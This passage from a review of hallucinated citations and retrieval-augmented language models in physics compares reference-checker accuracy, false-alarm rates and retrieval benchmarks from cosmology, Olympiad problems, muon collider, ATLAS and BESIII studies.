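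Many differences are harmless. Authors shorten long lists of names to "et al.", and a preprint often appears a year before the journal version. In one of Khajavi and colleagues' own examples, a reference to a paper by Virey gave the year as 2009, and the corrupted version changed it to 2008. But the paper's arXiv number begins with 0804, which means that the preprint appeared in April 2008, so the corrupted year is correct for the preprint.

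Some of the unchanged references may also contain errors. Another example gives 2009 as the year of a paper whose arXiv number dates it to October 2001. A checker could be marked down for correctly flagging the wrong year.

The invented references may also be easier to detect than those that models produce by accident. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini required each false title to contain at least one made-up name, such as HelioTrace, which a checker might find suspicious even without a search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that invented references in an earlier study often combined real authors with false titles, which makes them harder to spot by reading.

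### Checkers on real reference lists

Ready-made tools did much worse on real documents. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 genuine and 33 invented or otherwise faulty. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, out of 33 | Genuine references flagged, out of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
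|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the genuine ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute such mistakes partly to programs that misread references in PDF files and partly to incomplete records and indexes. HalluCiteChecker searches only arXiv and two computer science collections, so it can miss a genuine paper from another field. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) points out that a real but poorly indexed reference can get the same score as an invented one. In physics, this would particularly affect old conference proceedings and internal notes from large experiments.

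CiteCheck's searches also took longest for invented references, about 13 seconds on average compared with 6 for unchanged ones, because it usually had to try more sources before stopping.

### How common false references are in physics

Language models can hallucinate a large share of the references they write from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2026 test of 13 models in which each model hallucinated between 14% and 95% of its references. Tools built around literature search do far better. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from such tools and concluded that the tools almost never invent papers. The remaining problems were small errors copied from an index and citations of real papers that did not support the claim.

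Published papers contain far fewer false references than models produce from memory, because authors check some references and write many themselves. The 0.39% excess that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025 is about one reference in 250, averaged over all subjects. The rate in physics is probably below that average, because computer science, which makes up a large part of arXiv, had markedly higher rates.

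Their method could also miss some false references in physics. It matches titles, and Zhao and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that they excluded the 18.2% of references in their data that had no title. Many physics journals use a style that gives only authors, journal, volume and page, so the estimate would not include invented references in that style.

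Moderation and peer review remove only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions pass moderation. They also found that when biology preprints were published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. arXiv has since become stricter. According to Tay, it can ban authors for a year if there is clear evidence that they did not check text from a language model.

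False references can also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get an entry. A checker that accepted any matching entry would approve more invented references as they spread. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues accepted an entry based only on citations if at least three papers cited the work.

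### Real papers that do not support the claim

CiteCheck tests whether a reference describes a real paper, but not whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. If the muon explanation cited a real paper on muon decays near the detector instead of the invented one by Halvorsen and Petrescu, every detail of the reference could be correct, but the paper would contradict the claim that there is almost no background.

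Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented titles and harder to detect. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which seven models answered medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of their responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The two figures are compatible because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. If a response contained five independent statements, each with a 70% chance of being supported, only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of responses would be fully supported. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these rates may not describe current models.

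The same paper describes a possible cause. In a model that uses retrieval, whether the model attached a citation could be separated from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A well-placed citation is therefore weak evidence that the model took the statement from that paper. A checker still has to obtain the paper, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

### More false alarms than errors

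Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose an explanation contains 20 claims, one of them false, and a checker is right 90% of the time on true and false claims alike. On average, it flags 0.9 of the one false claim and 10% of the 19 true ones:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 0.9 + 1.9 = 2.8 flags.

Only 0.9 of the 2.8 flags are real errors, so about two in three are false alarms. The table shows how this proportion changes with the number of false claims.

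| False claims among 20 | Average flags | Real errors among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 32% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |

The checker is equally good in every row. As models make fewer errors, a larger share of its flags will be wrong, and readers may start to ignore them.

The effect is stronger for references because false ones are rarer. If 4 of 1,000 references are invented and a checker is right 98% of the time, it will flag about 4 invented references and 20 genuine ones. A third of the references in CiteCheck's test set were invented, so the same false-alarm rate would lower its scores only a little. Editors screening ordinary physics papers would see a much larger share of false alarms than such scores suggest.

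A second check on the flagged claims can help. If it is also right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the example with 20 claims will end with an average of 0.81 correct flags and 0.19 false alarms. That is one flag on average, and 81% of such flags will be correct. However, the chance of missing the false claim rises from 10% to 19%. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since two checkers that search the same index will both fail to find a paper that it lacks.

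Flagging only contradicted claims reduces false alarms, because a true claim no longer counts as an error when the search finds nothing about it. But this could miss invented details that no source contradicts, so readers may want a separate list of claims that the search neither confirmed nor contradicted.

The effect of false alarms depends on how the flags are used. A physicist who reads only the flagged claims and their evidence has about three claims to check instead of 20, and will see the false one nine times in ten. A program that deletes every flagged claim would remove about two true statements for each false one.

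## Does a curated knowledge base reduce errors?

A knowledge base is meant to prevent a model from writing false claims, while checkers look for them afterward. The best test would be to ask one model the same physics questions with and without retrieval, keeping the instructions otherwise identical. Specialists would then mark every claim as true or false without knowing which version they were reading.

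No published study of physics explanations appears to meet all these conditions. Several compare one model with and without retrieval, but they grade whole answers, exam solutions or computer programs. A study of muon collider questions counts unsupported claims but compares only different kinds of search.

### Cosmology questions about five papers

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery in Astrophysics* (Xu, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest gain. Cosmologists wrote 105 questions about five influential papers, including the Planck satellite's 2018 results and a 2016 measurement of how fast the universe is expanding. One cosmologist on the team marked all 945 answers from nine systems as right or wrong. PaperQA2, in the table, is a ready-made tool for answering questions from papers.

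| System | Model that wrote the answers | Source | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 16.2% |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Five papers | 86.7% |
| Search with OpenAI embeddings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Five papers | 85.7% |
| Search with Gemini embeddings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Five papers | 84.8% |
| OpenAI file search (two versions) | GPT-4.1 | Five papers | 89.5% and 91.4% |
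| PaperQA2 | GPT-4.1 | Five papers | 81.9% |
| PaperQA2, short answers | GPT-4.1 | Five papers | 73.3% |
| Perplexity | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Open web | 17.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, answered 17 questions correctly without retrieval and 89 to 91 with retrieval from the papers. Not all of the 88 answers marked wrong without retrieval contained false statements, because the cosmologist also marked an answer wrong if it left out a core idea.

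The instructions also differed. Without retrieval, Gemini could write at most two sentences, while the versions with retrieval had no such limit. The short-answer version of PaperQA2, which also used fewer passages, scored about nine points lower than the other PaperQA2 version, so length probably explains only a small part of the 70-point gap. The closed-book instructions also told Gemini that it had access to the five papers and did not give it the option to abstain, which encouraged guessing.

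The test made retrieval easier in other ways. Many questions named the paper that contained the answer, and the search covered only five papers. The program could pass up to 20 chunks of 5,000 tokens each to the model, which may have been a large part of the collection. Xu and colleagues expect worse results with thousands of papers and with questions that do not name their source.

### Problems that need reasoning

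Retrieval helps much less when no document contains the answer. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 390 physics Olympiad problems from 2019 to 2021. Their knowledge base held 2,662 earlier problems with solutions, and for each new problem the model received the two that looked most similar. The table shows the percentage of text problems solved with full marks, first without retrieval and then with four search methods.

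| Model | No retrieval | General embeddings | BM25 | Dragon+ | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 17.2 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 5.4 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 10.3 |

GPT-4 did slightly worse with every search method. Gemini Pro's jump to 30.5% is hard to interpret because its average mark fell slightly at the same time, from 5.30 to 5.19 out of 10. The grading was also rough. GPT-4 marked the solutions, and its mark was within three points of three experienced teachers' average in 87% of cases.

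All these models are several generations old, as are those in *Physics*, which also tried retrieval. The best model at the time solved 59.9% of its university-level problems. The weaknesses it lists include long chains of reasoning, false assumptions and misread questions, and a retrieved document does not obviously fix any of these. Newer models also gain little. Web search added only three right answers in 250 attempts across the five models that Chandra and colleagues tested.

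Shang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *HEPUKE*, found that a knowledge base gave a modest gain on a task that falls between looking up facts and solving problems. They asked a DeepSeek model to write analysis programs for BESIII, a particle detector at an electron–positron collider in Beijing. Each program specifies the data, the particle decay to look for and the conditions for keeping an event. The knowledge base contained 500 expert-written programs, and the test used 200 others. A model judge compared the physics in each generated program with the expert's version, ignoring differences in wording.

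The scores are percentages of the model's result when the researchers, with access to the expert's version, picked the most helpful of five retrieved programs afterwards. The model scored 58.5 without retrieval and 62.5 with the search's top-ranked program. The gain stayed between four and five points when the researchers changed the number of candidates or reworded the prompt. It rose to 6.5 points when they chose the example that most reduced the model's uncertainty about what to write.

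A simple formula shows why the same search can help one model and harm another. Let r be the chance that the search finds the right passage, a the model's accuracy with that passage, and b its accuracy with a wrong one. Then

accuracy with retrieval = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

With r = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.3, accuracy with retrieval is 88.5%. A model that gets 16% right from memory would gain about 72 percentage points, while one that gets 92% right would lose more than three. If the stronger model could usually ignore a wrong passage, so that b was 0.8, its accuracy would rise slightly to 93.5%. When a model is already accurate on a subject, whether retrieval is worthwhile can depend on how the model responds to bad passages.

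### The muon collider study

Jiang and colleagues counted unsupported claims directly, in the same field as the muon example. Their knowledge base contains 219 papers on muon colliders, split into 5,813 chunks. They wrote 40 questions, five of which cannot be answered from the papers. Each question has a reference answer and a list of unsupported claims to avoid. The reference answers contain 197 key points in total.

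The researchers compared search by keyword, search by meaning, a combination of the two, and an "agentic" system that plans several searches. The agentic system classifies the question and then writes up to five narrower ones. One test question was why a muon collider is especially sensitive to unusual interactions among four force-carrying particles. The narrower questions covered the scattering process in which these interactions would appear, the sensitivity of lepton colliders in general, and theoretical limits on the interactions. The system runs the combined keyword and meaning search for each question, removes duplicate chunks of text and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

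OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote all the answers. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Search | Good answers | Key points covered | Answers with unsupported claims | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 12 of 40 | 45.9% | 6 of 40 | 2 of 5 |
| Meaning | 20 of 40 | 55.1% | 6 of 40 | 3 of 5 |
| Combined | 17 of 40 | 50.2% | 6 of 40 | 3 of 5 |
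| Agentic | 24 of 40 | 79.3% | 5 of 40 | 3 of 5 |

The share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 15% to 12.5%, a difference of one answer in 40 that could easily be chance. Completeness improved much more, with the agentic system covering about 48 more of the 197 key points than search by meaning did.

The study reports only the error rate per answer, but more complete answers probably contain more claims, so the rate per claim may have fallen further. If the average answer grew from five claims to eight, and each flawed answer contained one unsupported claim, the rate per claim would have fallen from 3% (6 in 200) to 1.6% (5 in 320).

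Better search did not by itself produce better answers. On a separate set of 45 questions, the combined search ranked a relevant chunk first 34 times, compared with 31 for search by meaning, but it led to three fewer good answers. This may be because both methods placed a relevant chunk in the top five results for 43 questions. The model reads several chunks at once, so moving the right one from second place to first may change little.

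GPT-OSS-120B also graded the answers it had written. Model judges can rank systems well but still score them too high or too low. In the cosmology study, a Gemini judge gave scores 5 to 15 points higher than the human expert's, and an OpenAI judge usually gave scores 2 to 8 points lower. Both largely preserved the order of the systems. A difference of one answer in 40 is smaller than such scoring errors.

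The muon study did not test GPT-OSS-120B without the papers, so it cannot show whether they reduced unsupported claims.

### An assistant for the ATLAS experiment

The case for retrieval is strongest when the documents are private. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the roughly 6,000 members of the ATLAS experiment at CERN. The assistant searches more than 30,000 mostly internal documents, including wiki pages, software guides, papers, lectures and nearly 14,000 forum threads in which members answer each other's questions.

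The researchers tested the search with 1,000 questions each from the wiki, the software guides and the forum. For the wiki and the guides, they had a language model write questions from individual passages, in the role of a new student, an experienced analyst or a specialist. For the forum, they used members' real questions.

Wiki pages were the hardest to find, partly because a chunk taken from a long procedure or table can be hard to understand alone. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 mini read each chunk with its parent document and write a short note on its context, which they stored with the chunk. They also trained the embedding network on ATLAS questions and answers. Together, these changes more than doubled how often the right wiki document ranked first, and the notes helped more than the training. Similar notes could also help with physics formulas, whose conditions often appear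 a page earlier.

How the program ranks documents also matters. A score that rewards placing the right document near the top rose from about 50% to 65% when the program combined its keyword and meaning searches by reciprocal rank fusion. A reranker raised the score to about 71% but was too slow for everyday use.

Egan and colleagues compared the models that write the answers by keeping the search fixed and using another model to judge whether each answer was correct. The open GPT-OSS models scored highest. They did not run the test without retrieval, so it does not measure how many errors the documents prevent. The test also uses questions whose answers are known to be in the collection, whereas real users do not know what the collection contains.

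The researchers also tried having a model judge each answer and request a new one if the quality was too low. This worked best when the judge was a different model from the one that wrote the answer, and it corrected over 15% of the initially wrong answers. They left it out of the working system because it slowed replies.

User votes are a poor substitute for grading. Two people asked almost the same question about how the experiment measures positions in one of its detectors. They received comparably good answers, but one person voted for the answer they got and the other voted against theirs.

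### Missing passages

The ATLAS assistant can give an unsupported answer when its document collection does not settle a question. In real use, one member asked what "trigger type 0x84", a technical code, meant. The assistant confidently linked it to an operation of a particular chip, though the documents it had found did not settle the meaning. It handled another such question well. When asked who coordinated one of the trigger groups, it replied that the documents did not name anyone and pointed to the group's mailing lists.

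In the muon study, all three systems that went beyond keyword search answered two of the five unanswerable questions instead of abstaining. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature*. Their collection has 378 documents on silicon detectors, which track particles in collider experiments. They instructed the model to use only the supplied passages and to reply "ABSTAIN" if these passages were insufficient. With combined search, the model abstained on all 12 unanswerable questions in the main test.

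With only twelve questions, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. A system that abstained on everything would also have scored 12 out of 12. Gao and colleagues did not grade the answers to the other questions, so the study does not show whether the strict prompt led to fewer useful answers. But such a prompt works with any existing model, with no need to train it to abstain.

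### Wrong passages

In the main test of the silicon detector study, search by meaning placed the right paper among its first five results 92% of the time, but the right passage only 63% of the time. Combined search found the right passage for 92% of the answerable questions in that test and 95% in a second set.

Whether an answer is correct can depend on which passage the model uses. One of the researchers' example questions is how precisely a type of sensor measures time after a stated dose of radiation. The same paper may also report the precision before irradiation, after a lower dose and at several voltages. A model that copied any of these figures would give a result that is in the paper but applies to different conditions from those in the question.

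The best search method depends on the field. Keyword search alone found the right passage for 90% of the main silicon detector questions, about as often as combined search did. For the muon collider questions, keyword search placed a relevant passage in the first five results only 47% of the time. Silicon detector papers use fixed names and acronyms, while the muon questions often use different words from the papers, such as "beam-induced background" instead of "backgrounds from muon decays".

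Wider searches can also make results worse. When Gao and colleagues followed links in a graph of related concepts, the share of questions with the right passage in the first five results fell to 35%. The graph brought in passages about neighboring technologies, which pushed the exact evidence down the list. They recommend this method for exploring a subject, not for finding evidence. This fits with McGreivy and colleagues' use of their graph to answer a question that no single paper answered.

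Some search methods add errors of their own. In one, a model drafts a plausible answer and the program searches for passages that resemble the draft. Egan and colleagues found that this method retrieved more of the right documents but often introduced hallucinated context, so they did not use it.

*SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems that plan their own searches, describes the related risk that a false claim in an early step becomes the basis for the next search and that later steps then reinforce it. The review also cites a study of retrieval-based tools for legal research, some of which hallucinated at rates of up to 33%, although their vendors had claimed otherwise. One cause it names is passages that are on the right topic but contain too few facts to answer the question.

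### Outdated and mistaken sources

A member of ATLAS asked the assistant how many "ATLAS Weeks", the collaboration's regular meetings, there had been. Based on two old wiki pages, it answered that there had been two, in 2001 and 2002. The meeting calendar lists hundreds, but the assistant cannot search all of it.

The ATLAS wiki has more than 35,000 pages, and authors often leave them unrevised after moving on to other work. Egan and colleagues therefore included only the 4,450 pages modified in the previous five years. This removes many outdated pages but cannot guarantee that the rest are current, because a small edit makes an old page count as recent. For some facts that change often, a link is better than a stored answer. The assistant pointed to the official page instead of quoting a number when asked for the total amount of collision data in the current run. It now sends questions about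 who holds a post to the appointments database.

When a supplied document is wrong, the model's answer depends partly on its instructions. *RAG-Stress* (2026), which tests how far models rely on supplied documents, uses two versions of these instructions. The strict version tells the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they appear mistaken. The soft version tells it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts.

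If the document were the first section's lecture handout, which misprints the muon lifetime, a model that followed the strict instructions would repeat the error, while one that followed the soft instructions would probably correct it. But when a document contains a new measurement that has replaced a familiar value, a model following the soft instructions may give the old value instead. Soft instructions also don't help the model correct a misprint of a rare value it never learned.

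Language models can often answer a question correctly when no false passage contradicts the answer. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses general knowledge questions paired with false passages. Without the passages, five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 60% to 93% of the questions correctly in two of the three sets, and 39% to 61% in the third. These are the answers that a false passage could turn wrong. The mistake in the 2006 theorem about the two Higgs doublet model would be harder for a language model to reject, because the published literature had long contained it.

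### Misused passages

A model can also misuse a passage that is correct and relevant. In the Olympiad study, models sometimes mistakenly applied a condition from a retrieved problem to the new one, despite an explicit instruction in the prompt not to. Some models made the same kind of error in the test by Chandra and colleagues, where they misapplied a published black-hole calculation.

Retrieved solutions can also affect the form of an answer. Some of the old Olympiad solutions gave only guidance, and models shown them sometimes did the same and never reached a final answer.

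The BESIII programs give the most detailed evidence on copying. An analysis selects events using cuts, which are limits on measured quantities, and the right limits depend on the particle decay under study. Shang and colleagues measured how much each example program reduced the model's uncertainty as it wrote the cuts. Quality was highest, at 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the reduction was small. It fell to about 0.60 when the reduction was largest, because the model copied limits and decay details that did not apply to the new analysis.

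A very confident answer after retrieval can be a warning sign that the model copied an example. The most useful examples gave the model a structure but left it to work out the details. Examples that increased its uncertainty did about as badly as the ones it copied, usually because they conflicted with the task. The group with the largest reduction in uncertainty had only 21 programs, so its figure is imprecise.

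Retrieving more passages can also reduce accuracy. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 one, two or three solved problems with each of their four search methods. On average, GPT-4 got full marks on 26.2% of problems with one example, 25.0% with two and 23.9% with three, compared with 26.4% without any. The differences are small, but Zheng and colleagues suggest that long inputs distract the model. When GPT-4 compared its answers with and without retrieval and chose the better one, it scored between 27.0% and 28.5%, slightly higher than without retrieval.

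### Curated collections and the open web

Only the cosmology study directly compares a curated collection with open web search. Perplexity, which searched the web, got 18 of the 105 questions right, one more than Gemini did from memory. The systems with the five papers got 77 to 96 right. Xu and colleagues conclude that unfiltered web search is not enough for expert questions.

However, the comparison changes several things at once. Perplexity used a different model and could write no more than three sentences. Its instructions named the five papers and told it to use nothing else, so the test partly measured whether it could find and read specific papers online. The results also date from 2025, and web search clearly helped a later model, GPT 5.4, classify references. A fair test would give one current model the same questions with each source in turn.

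Curated knowledge bases also differ in how carefully their papers are selected. Cosmologists chose the five papers by hand. The silicon detector collection came from broad keyword searches of a physics database, with the newest papers added first until the collection reached a fixed size. A collection built this way may lack an old but essential paper that a web search could find.

Larger collections are harder to search, even if every document in them is good. Shang and colleagues also tested retrieval with 1,000 questions on some 700 BESIII papers. Although the answers were in the collection, the standard version of their system got only about 50% right after an average of five rounds of searching. A version that stopped after three rounds got about 48%. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by dropping any that a model could answer without the right passages, so a closed-book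 score on the same questions would be artificially low.

The open web is rarely an alternative to a curated knowledge base for internal documents. Most ATLAS documentation, for example, is open only to members of the collaboration, so a public search engine cannot find it.
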